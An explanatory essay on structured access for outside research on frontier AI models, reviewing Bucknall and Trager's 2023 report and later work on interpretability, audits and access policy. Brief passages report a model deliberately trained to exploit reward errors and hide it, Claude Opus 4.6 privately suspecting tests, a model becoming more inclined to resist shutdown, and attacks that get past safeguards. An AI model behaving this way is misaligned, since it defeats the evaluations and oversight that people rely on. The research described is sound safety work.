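# Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models: Bucknall and Trager's 2023 Report and What Followed

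## What is structured access, and which forms of access does the report distinguish?

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a controlled channel while its developer keeps the model itself. By 2023, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, mostly provided access in roughly this way. OpenAI offered GPT-4 and Google offered PaLM 2 through chatbots and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Neither company released the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights can run the model unsupervised and retrain it for any purpose, so keeping them private made misuse easier to prevent and also served the companies' commercial interests.

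This made the models harder to study for people outside the companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data, then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. A university researcher with a puzzling result from GPT-4 therefore had very little information to help explain it. OpenAI planned to share more with some outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

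### Shevlane's middle course

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) had already described a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it entirely. He defined structured access as the construction of "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", using software and, often, administrative rules. This should prevent harmful use, whether intended or not, and stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Safeguards offer little protection if users can get around them. For example, a developer can keep a dangerous skill out of a model's training, but once the weights are public, a user can train the skill back in.

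Shevlane calls the rules on who may use a system, and for what, "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that objects to the use of its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to use the model that way. "Modification and reproduction controls" protect these rules from circumvention.

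Like other software, a file of model weights is both information that people can read and copy and a tool they can use on the right computer. Publishing the file shares both, whereas structured access shares only the tool. Withholding selected pieces of information is a poor substitute for structured access, as Shevlane showed with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had the complete model, and the others could do nothing with it.

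Shevlane thought cloud services were the natural way to provide structured access. When a model runs on the user's own machine, the developer can encrypt it or obscure its structure, but cannot watch what the user does with it. When it runs on the developer's servers, the user has no copy to alter, and the developer can monitor requests, cut off people who break the rules, change the rules later, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Capping the number of queries also hinders "model stealing", in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of the old one. His main example was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which outside developers could build into their products only with OpenAI's approval.

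Shevlane wanted different users to have different kinds of access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his plain-language summary of the idea, proposed giving researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users have, and copies of a model from earlier stages of its training. His 2022 chapter describes two more arrangements. In one, a researcher sends the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer runs it and returns the results. In the other, the interface gives deeper access to approved researchers who agree not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open the question of how much a developer can expose before an attacker could rebuild it.

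Shevlane addressed the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers, and that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. This seems right, but it depends on institutions that Shevlane could only propose. Until they exist, the company that built a model also decides who may examine it.

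### The 2023 report and its two questions

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) tries to specify what researchers would need if they were given deeper access than customers. Robert Trager proposed and supervised the project. Benjamin Bucknall set its direction, did the research and wrote the text while he was a Winter Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Shevlane gave guidance and feedback throughout. GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Trager also worked, issued the report on 27 October 2023.

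The report's goal is "minimal sufficient access", the least access a researcher needs to carry out a given project. Bucknall and Trager asked how limited access to frontier models was affecting research at the time, and which kinds of access AI researchers considered most important in different research areas. They drew on 66 published papers and twelve interviews. They first needed terms for the different kinds of access, because "access to GPT-4" might mean anything from typing into a chat window to modifying the weights.

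### Nineteen forms of access in five categories

Their taxonomy covers language models built on the transformer design and applies only partly to other systems.

| Form of access | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| **Sampling** | |
| A.1 Basic sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect the outputs |
| A.2 Logits and probabilities | See how likely each possible next token is |
| A.3 Sampling algorithms | Choose how the software picks a token from those probabilities |
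| **Fine-tuning** | |
| B.1 Supervised | Train the model further on a set of examples |
| B.2 Custom loss | Decide what the further training penalises, or freeze parts of the model |
| B.3 Reinforcement learning | Train the model further on a reward signal |
| **Inspecting** | |
| C.1 Parameters | Read the weights |
| C.2 Activations and attention | Read the intermediate values for one input |
| C.3 Gradients | See how training on one input would change each weight |
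| C.4 Embeddings and residual stream | Read what passes between the model's layers |
| C.5 Custom functions | Run calculations on any of these values and leave them unchanged |
| **Modifying** | |
| D.1 Parameters | Change the weights |
| D.2 Activations and attention | Overwrite intermediate values while the model runs |
| D.3 Embeddings and residual stream | Overwrite what passes between layers |
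| D.4 Custom functions | Run calculations that alter any of these values during a run |
| **Meta** | |
| E.1 Training data | Read the data, search it, or learn facts about it |
| E.2 Training snapshots | Study the model as it was at earlier stages of training |
| E.3 Model families | Compare related models that differ in a known way |
| E.4 Model information | Learn the architecture, the size or the training procedure |

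A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a sampling algorithm then picks one. Basic sampling resembles ordinary chatbot use, except that a researcher can automate it. A program can send the same prompt a thousand times, which lets the researcher measure how often the model responds in a particular way.

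Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its score on a loss function, a formula that measures how far an output falls short. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies the examples and the developer typically supplies the loss function. If researchers can customise the loss function, they can add terms that penalise or encourage particular behaviour. Reinforcement learning is harder to offer as a service because it can require several training stages, extra models that estimate the reward, and people to rate outputs.

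Inspection covers everything a researcher might read from the model while it processes an input. Gradients are the updates that training would make to the weights, computed here but not applied. Custom functions include "probes", small classifiers that learn to predict some feature, such as the language of a passage, from a model's internal values. A researcher can train a probe without seeing those values, because the developer's computers can feed them to the probe and send back only its accuracy.

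The same holds for modification. Bucknall and Trager give the example of ablation, in which a researcher sets part of a model to zero, or to its average value, and observes the effect. For example, a researcher could ask the server to run a hundred arithmetic problems with a named component switched on, then again with it switched off. If the score falls from 90 to 40, the component matters for arithmetic, and the researcher has learned this without seeing any of the model's internal values. Path patching, which copies the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, could also be done without seeing those values. A developer can therefore allow modification and refuse inspection. Modification access still reveals something about the model's internals, because a researcher who can name a component knows that it exists.

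"Meta" access concerns which models the developer makes available and what outsiders know about them. Access to training data can mean the whole dataset, a few summary facts, or a limited number of queries about whether a given string of text is in it. Even limited queries would let an evaluator check whether the test questions were in the training data. Snapshots of a model at different points in training would show how an ability develops. Access to a model family allows controlled comparisons. If two models share their data and training procedure and differ only in size, size is the likely cause of any difference in what they can do.

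### Black, grey and white boxes

Much of the later literature uses coarser terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper, which Bucknall co-authored, uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for documentation, training data and a company's own test results, which overlaps with much of the meta category. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, an extreme form of Shevlane's separation of tool from information in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights.

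Papers differ on what black-box, grey-box and white-box access include. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and only fine-tuning with custom loss functions as white-box. They also class access to training snapshots as black-box, because evaluators only send prompts to them, whereas Bucknall and Trager class it as meta access. A statement that an evaluator had "grey-box access" may therefore mean that they could see a list of probabilities or that they could retrain the model. The nineteen-item list is clumsier but leaves less room for such misunderstanding.

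### What the probabilities add to the samples

The gap between basic sampling (A.1) and logits (A.2) looks minor in the table. A small calculation shows its size. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Suppose a model can answer a question with one of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "perhaps", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.5, they are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 1.

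So in a hundred samples, a researcher should see "perhaps" about nine times at temperature 1 and once or twice at temperature 0.5. An evaluator who cannot control the temperature (A.3) could easily conclude that the model almost never answers "perhaps".

Now suppose the researcher wants to know the 0.090 itself. With samples alone, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

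and bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 820 samples. Halving the error again would take four times as many. If the interface returns the logits, one call gives the exact figure, and the researcher can work out the probabilities at every other temperature from the same three numbers. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. For a token with a probability of one in 100,000, an estimate good to within a tenth of its value needs some ten million samples.

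Logits give the probabilities for only one position in the text. A researcher can calculate the probability of a particular sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a threat or a lie can be worded in a great many ways. To measure how often a model produces threats or lies, the researcher will usually still have to sample its outputs.

### What three companies offered in August 2023

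Bucknall and Trager checked their taxonomy against the public APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as they stood on 10 August 2023.

| Form of access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sampling (A.1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logits and probabilities (A.2) | Five likeliest tokens | No | No |
| Sampling algorithms (A.3) | Yes | Basic settings | Basic settings |
| Supervised fine-tuning (B.1) | Base GPT-3 models only | Not as standard | No |
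| Model families (E.3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| All other forms | No | No | No |

The last row covers fourteen of the nineteen forms. None of the three companies let API users fine-tune with a custom loss or reinforcement learning, or inspect or modify a model's internals. OpenAI and Google sold "embeddings", but these came from separate functions that convert a user's text into numbers, and they did not reveal what happens inside a model as it generates text.

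OpenAI offers the most access in the table, but its entries describe its API as a whole, and its best model, GPT-4, came with less. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, listed log probabilities among the features still missing from the chat API, the interface it was encouraging customers to use for GPT-4. Fine-tuning of GPT-4 was not available either. In August 2023, researchers studying OpenAI's frontier model could in effect only sample from it with adjustable settings.

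Parts of the catalogue were also soon outdated. On 22 August, twelve days after the catalogue's date and two months before the report came out, OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model below GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Log probabilities reached the chat API by December, again for at most five top tokens at each position, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains. Access to older models was about to shrink. Bucknall and Trager cite an OpenAI family of four sizes of GPT-3, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* confirmed that the company would switch off all four on 4 January 2024 and offer two models in their place.

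## What did the report find about the access researchers need, and how strong is its evidence?

Bucknall and Trager wanted to find out how much limited access held back safety research. They counted the forms of access that published papers had used, and asked researchers which projects they had dropped or changed for lack of access.

### Sixty-six papers

Bucknall and Trager started with safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and two smaller AI safety groups, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They then added papers that cited these and filtered the results by hand. They collected the papers between 3 and 7 April 2023. The final set had 66 papers, 30 from the five organisations and 36 that cited their work.

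Bucknall and Trager sorted the papers into four areas. Alignment researchers try to make a system behave as its users want. Evaluation researchers develop tests of what a system can do and how safe it is. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a system works inside, and robustness researchers try to make it handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

| Research area | Papers | Model built by the authors' own organisation | Open model | API only | Mixture |
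|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 66 | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 |

Only six papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. Company researchers had internal access to the model in 26 of their 37 papers, whereas academics had it in one of 18. Academics mostly used open models (ten papers) or an API (five).

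Almost every paper involved sampling from a model, and almost 75% of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning one. Most of the inspection and modification of model internals was in interpretability papers, which used activations slightly more than other internals. Robustness papers used token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning more than evaluation or interpretability papers did. Alignment and evaluation papers often used model families.

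### Twelve interviews

Six of the twelve interviewees worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Five were senior researchers, five were doctoral students and two held junior posts. Eight were mainly affiliated with universities, though two of them were on sabbatical at companies, and the other four worked for private AI firms. Most interviews lasted about half an hour. Bucknall and Trager labelled the notable quotations by topic and identified seven themes.

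The first theme, raised by seven of the eight academics, was that access often determines which projects go ahead. One academic wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of outputs supply the reward. OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison was impossible.

Some research also needs the largest models. Seven interviewees brought up "emergent abilities", which appear only in large models. One wanted to study the mechanism behind variable binding, the ability to follow a conversation after being told, for example, that X stands for sunflowers. GPT-4 did this easily, but it and the other models that could do it were closed to inspection. The open models of the time struggled, including one with 20 billion parameters, and the researcher doubted that it was worth looking for the mechanism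 in a model that could barely do the task.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information. One was interested in a finding that a model trained with human feedback had become more inclined to resist being shut down. The model may have learned this from text in its training data, or it may have developed the tendency without such text, which would be far more worrying. Outsiders could not tell which without the data. Another interviewee's team guessed that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small part of the model, and they fine-tuned a second model the same way to make the two comparable, but they had no way to check the guess.

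One of the 66 papers also contained a wrong guess of this kind. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a writer called janus, observed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave more confident and less varied answers than the base model. The original title blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for spreading the mistake and said the observations still stood. OpenAI then published an index describing how it had trained its models. It had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on examples that people had either written or given the top rating.

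Once the training methods were known, other researchers could test the original explanation. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported experiments in which mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. This did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause, because earlier models had generated some of the top-rated examples and OpenAI had not explained how it trained those models. Still, the index, a page of documentation, had corrected an error that had circulated for months, and an interviewee who used it called it "hugely helpful".

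The interviewees were less concerned about access for evaluation, where they thought researchers could still do much useful work by sampling alone, provided they could sample a lot. A doctoral student pointed out that statistically sound experiments get expensive when the researcher pays for every query. Another interviewee described studies in which one model writes prompts for a second, and a third grades the second's answers. These studies may need only sampling from each model, but an API has to be flexible enough to connect them.

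Researchers also differed in how much they relied on knowing a model's architecture. Those in alignment and interpretability built assumptions about it into their methods. Evaluators generally did not, because they tested behaviour and could run the same tests on any system that took in and produced text. Bucknall and Trager doubted that this would hold for models that use tools or handle images.

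The last two themes concerned interpretability. One researcher said that for this work "you'd need everything". Another thought researchers could map where a model does certain computations without seeing the numbers involved, but a third thought even this would reveal much of the architecture. All agreed that the field was young, but they disagreed about its prospects. One hoped for a tool that could find signs of untruthfulness inside any model, but called the idea "pretty pie-in-the-sky". Another compared the field to neuroscience, which this researcher thought had barely advanced in thirty years towards explaining how the brain works.

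### Four takeaways

Bucknall and Trager drew four main conclusions:

- Limited access stops some research projects.
- Missing information about models limits what researchers can conclude from their results.
- Basic sampling is enough for many current evaluations, but may not be for similar evaluations of future models.
- Interpretability could become crucial for judging what models can do and how safe they are.

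They also worked out what each area needs.

| Research area | Main access needs |
|---|---|
| Alignment | All kinds of fine-tuning, model families, information about the model |
| Evaluation | Automated sampling and model families, preferably fine-tuning; training data and model information to explain a result |
| Interpretability | Reading and changing both weights and activations |
| Robustness | Fine-tuning and gradients |

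Evaluators want to be able to fine-tune models because some abilities show up only after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned earlier, an evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability that a little extra training would reveal.

### What the evidence can support

Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that they had few papers on robustness. They do not discuss the other weaknesses, which can be inferred from their tables and appendices.

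The biggest weakness in the evidence is that the papers show only what access researchers used, which was limited to what they could get. No interpretability paper relied on an API alone, but that was almost inevitable because no company's API exposed a model's internals. The same problem affects the finding that evaluation needs little access. At least four of the six API papers were evaluations by academics, who may have used sampling because it was enough for their work, or may have chosen to do evaluations because they had no other access.

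Five evaluation papers came from organisations that had built the model themselves. If those researchers also did little more than sample from the model, then sampling was probably enough. Bucknall and Trager's figures don't settle this, because they break down the forms of access by research area but not by area and source of the model together. However, they list all 66 papers, so anyone could do the count.

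The counts can also overstate need, because they record the access researchers used, not the least access that would have been enough. For example, a researcher who has the weights may read activations directly even when a probe run on the developer's server would have given the same answer.

The interviews partly make up for this because they revealed projects that never became papers. They are good evidence that limited access stops some research, but they cannot show how much research was lost or how valuable it would have been. The interviewees also had an obvious interest in more access, and only two of them worked on interpretability, the area said to need the most access.

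The access needs the report gives for robustness research are best treated as guesses. None of the researchers interviewed worked on robustness, so these findings rest on seven papers, and each paper accounts for about 14 points of any percentage. Judging by their titles, at least three of the seven concern systems that handle images, although the taxonomy is for language models.

The sample was also shaped by starting from five organisations, because outside work entered only if it cited a paper from one of them. Companies wrote 37 of the 66 papers, which helps explain why internal access was so common. Bucknall and Trager excluded papers mainly about reinforcement-learning systems and those that fitted better in the social or political sciences. The first exclusion is reasonable for a study of language models, and work such as Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, which fine-tunes a language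 model with reinforcement learning, stayed in. The second probably removed some studies of AI's social effects, which outsiders are well placed to do.

Most of the papers Bucknall and Trager collected were also not strictly about frontier models. The two finished collecting them within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, when most interpretability research used tiny models, some with a single layer. Reading every weight is a normal way to study such a model, but the same work on a frontier model might not require it.

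The report's evidence is strongest for the need for more information about models. Eight interviewees raised it, and published work also supports it. Besides the mode-collapse post, Bucknall and Trager cite a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who left out a comparison between two groups of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether the groups differed in anything other than instruction tuning.

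### Interpretability since 2023

The report's findings on interpretability are the most outdated. One interviewee said that no technique was mature enough to reveal anything useful about the largest models, or cheap enough to run on them. By 2026, Anthropic was using such techniques to check its frontier models before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with several interpretability methods as part of the model's alignment assessment.

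Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one technique from that audit. They make two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation, $h$, and writes a short text, $z$, describing it. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction, $\hat{h}(z)$:

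$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training favours informative texts because a text that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries to keep it readable. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

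Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Texts generated from the model's activations suggested that it had inferred, on very thin evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The 2023 interviewee who could not interpret a worrying behaviour had asked for the training data. In this case, the researchers used activations to work out what to look for in the data and then confirmed it there, so the two forms of access worked best together.

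In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal this. Agents equipped with the new tool could find the root cause without any training data.

The technique also picked up signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. On ten of sixteen evaluations, such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in a set of real coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. An evaluator who could only sample the model's outputs would have seen no sign of suspicion in those seven, and might have trusted the results too much.

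The tool's output can include false details, however. For a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and check important findings by other means. They also warn against treating their figures as the true rate at which the model suspects a test. In one evaluation, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

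Recent work also supports the 2023 warning that sampling might not remain enough for evaluation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now needs interpretability for safety work, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly forecasts that access to internals will matter more for outside assessment as black-box testing reaches its limits.

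Two teams have since moved away from the field's more ambitious goals. Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term focus on fully understanding how models work to research that should help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. The interviewee who made the comparison with neuroscience was also doubtful about the larger goal. But auditors can use a model's internals well before anyone fully understands them, which strengthens the case for access to activations beyond what Bucknall and Trager could show in 2023.

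## What does the report recommend, and what do its critics say?

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research APIs, which would give vetted researchers more functions and more information than ordinary customers get. A developer could run a research API on the same systems as its commercial API or as a separate service. A separate service might be better if strict security would slow down the commercial API. They propose five features in addition to the extensive sampling that existing APIs already allowed.

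### Five features

Eight of the twelve interviewees had complained about missing information. The proposal would have developers disclose which model a researcher was using, its size, how they had fine-tuned it and what was in its training data. Some of this can be approximate. A researcher studying how abilities grow with size needs only the relative sizes of the models in a family, not their exact parameter counts. Bucknall and Trager would still restrict such information to the most trusted researchers, on condition that they did not share it, and they accept that this could prevent some results from being published. The restriction is a serious drawback. OpenAI's model index helped to correct the mode-collapse error because anyone could read it.

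Researchers would also see logits, and could choose the sampling algorithm and its settings, which affect how much of a model's behaviour an evaluator sees. They also need probabilities to calculate perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

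A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. OpenAI offered a list of the five most likely tokens, which doesn't include that probability when the actual next token isn't among the five.

Old models would stay available after new ones came out, so that other researchers could repeat an experiment or compare a model with its successor. This would rule out decisions like OpenAI's plan to switch off four GPT-3 models in January 2024.

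Researchers would at least be able to fine-tune a model on examples, and trusted researchers who could show a need would get more flexible forms of fine-tuning. The developer would also explain its fine-tuning algorithm so that researchers could compare results across models. Bucknall and Trager considered this disclosure fairly safe because it need not reveal anything about the underlying model.

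Lastly, the report recommends that developers offer model families, which help researchers trace an ability to its cause. Commercial APIs already provided some of this access. Bucknall and Trager warn that information about families could help others build similar models, so they suggest sharing the more sensitive details only with more trusted researchers.

Bucknall and Trager's proposed API offers no way to inspect or modify a model's internals, because weights and activations are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. It would therefore do little for interpretability, the field they had found to need the most access, and it would not supply the gradients that robustness researchers use. They also acknowledge that it would not support research on pretraining or provide the human labellers and multi-model setups that some alignment projects need.

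### Limiting proliferation, and the costs

Bucknall and Trager see proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who could misuse them, as one of the biggest obstacles to deeper access. Even disclosing a model's size can contribute, because it gives other developers a target. Ordinary samples of a model's output can also contribute, because others can use them for the "model stealing" that Shevlane described.

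Bucknall and Trager therefore suggest "differentiated access", in which a developer would give the more sensitive forms of access only to researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements, and would give shallower access to many more people. Even the most trusted researchers would get only the access their project required, and applicants might have to show that their own security was good enough. A board independent of the developer's own research could weigh the risks and benefits of each project.

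Technical methods could reduce the trust this takes. Emma Bluemke and colleagues propose "federated evaluation", in which outsiders test a model while the developer limits their view of its most sensitive parts. The organisation OpenMined proposes giving auditors mock versions of a model and its data. The auditors would use these to write their tests, which would then run remotely on the real system. Such methods were still under development in 2023.

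A trusted third party could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers, or host joint safety research by companies and universities. It could apply the same standards to every company. But Bucknall and Trager warn that it could breach competition law, make it too hard for newcomers to enter AI research, or concentrate more power in the leading firms.

Developers would face several burdens. Each added function gives attackers another possible way to attack the system, and someone with full access to a model's activations can infer its weights approximately, without much difficulty, instead of copying them directly. Running the service takes money and computing power, which a company may not want to spend unless the outside research benefits it. Disclosing training data could cause legal trouble. When a user called apc shared Shevlane's essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion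 site for AI safety researchers, commenters added that good research tools are hard to build and harder to make suitable for outsiders, and that checking for prohibited uses takes staff time.

### Whether the access is deep enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box access, along with documents, data and internal test results from the developer. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can prove that a model has none. For example, an auditor who can only query a model has to check its answers for signs that it panders to users' politics. An auditor with access to the model's internals can train a probe on them to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of answers that show no pandering, though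 a poor probe would fail too.

White-box access also helps auditors find failures. They can use gradients to work out how to change an input so that a model misbehaves. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence, and that early norms tend to persist.

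*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access on the grounds that it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any system design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

Casper and colleagues give a better reply themselves, in a section that Bucknall helped to write. A sufficiently flexible research API could give auditors what amounts to white-box access. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. So the disagreement is about how much a research API should allow, and the case for allowing more has grown stronger since 2023. Anthropic's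 use of interpretability in its own audits weakens the claim that the methods are immature. But a model's internals are as sensitive as ever, and Casper and colleagues concede that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API is an open problem. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

### Protection from the developer

Access does little for researchers who may lose it for doing their research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety testing, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented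 its image generator's "visual plagiarism problem". Their evidence comes partly from informal discussions among researchers who had gone ahead with such work, so it cannot show how many others the terms deterred.

They ask companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical one, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it suspended them.

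An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on a later judgment of what the person did, so misuse can still be punished. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company that sees suspicious queries has to decide immediately whether to cut off the user's access.

A research API would solve part of the problem, since an approved researcher has permission to do the work. But none of Bucknall and Trager's five features protects a researcher whose findings embarrass the company, and their confidentiality agreements would give the company another ground for complaint. A safe harbour protects anyone who tests the public product but gives no access to logits or weights. Researchers need both, though the safe harbour may be easier to win, since OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic safety research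 after reading an early draft of the proposal.

### Who decides who gets in

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, describe companies' access decisions as often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants without connections at OpenAI sometimes never heard back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone there helped.

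Bucknall and Trager themselves warned that differentiated access would raise difficult questions about who qualifies, what counts as research and how to decide fairly. The board they suggest would answer these questions only in part. It would be independent of the firm's own research but not necessarily of the firm, so the firm could staff it from its policy department.

Kembery and Reed propose that each company publish rules in advance stating which groups could have which forms of access, on what evidence, and when it would withdraw that access. A rejected applicant could then point to the rules, although the company would still apply them. Longpre and colleagues would go further and let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, with each institution answering for any misuse of its own accounts. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data. Under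 this proposal, the company would no longer decide individual applications, but it might still choose the institutions, and Longpre and colleagues warn that it could pick very few or leave out its critics.

### The case for open weights

Researchers who can download a model's weights avoid most of these problems. Kembery and Reed name Meta, Mozilla and LAION among the organisations that have associated themselves with open release. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers like open release partly because they could attack Meta's Llama models on their own computers without risking the loss of an account.

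Open weights do well against Bucknall and Trager's own list. Researchers can see logits, use any sampling algorithm, do any kind of fine-tuning and keep a version that never changes. They can also study the internals that the research API leaves out. Open weights don't reveal the training data, however, and *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that someone has to provide the computing infrastructure to run them. A poorly funded laboratory may therefore get more practical use from an API.

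The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, write that one bad release anywhere creates an indefinite worldwide risk, and that governments cannot track who is using the model or for what. They also warn that too much caution could concentrate power and delay safety research during what may be a critical period, while models are still fairly safe to study. They suggest exploring interfaces, such as fine-tuning APIs, that support more uses and that a developer can still withdraw.

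Open weights are better for research than any API could be if the model is too weak to do much harm. But releasing weights can't be undone, so the danger of a mistake grows with the model's abilities, and Bucknall and Trager were writing about the most capable models.

### Security risks

Giving the weights only to approved researchers is still unsafe, because the weights can leak. Meta did this with its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the leak as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support. Drawing on 39 experts, including Trager, they rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. Some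 of their ratings follow.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Copying the know-how | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying, including logits | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
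| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

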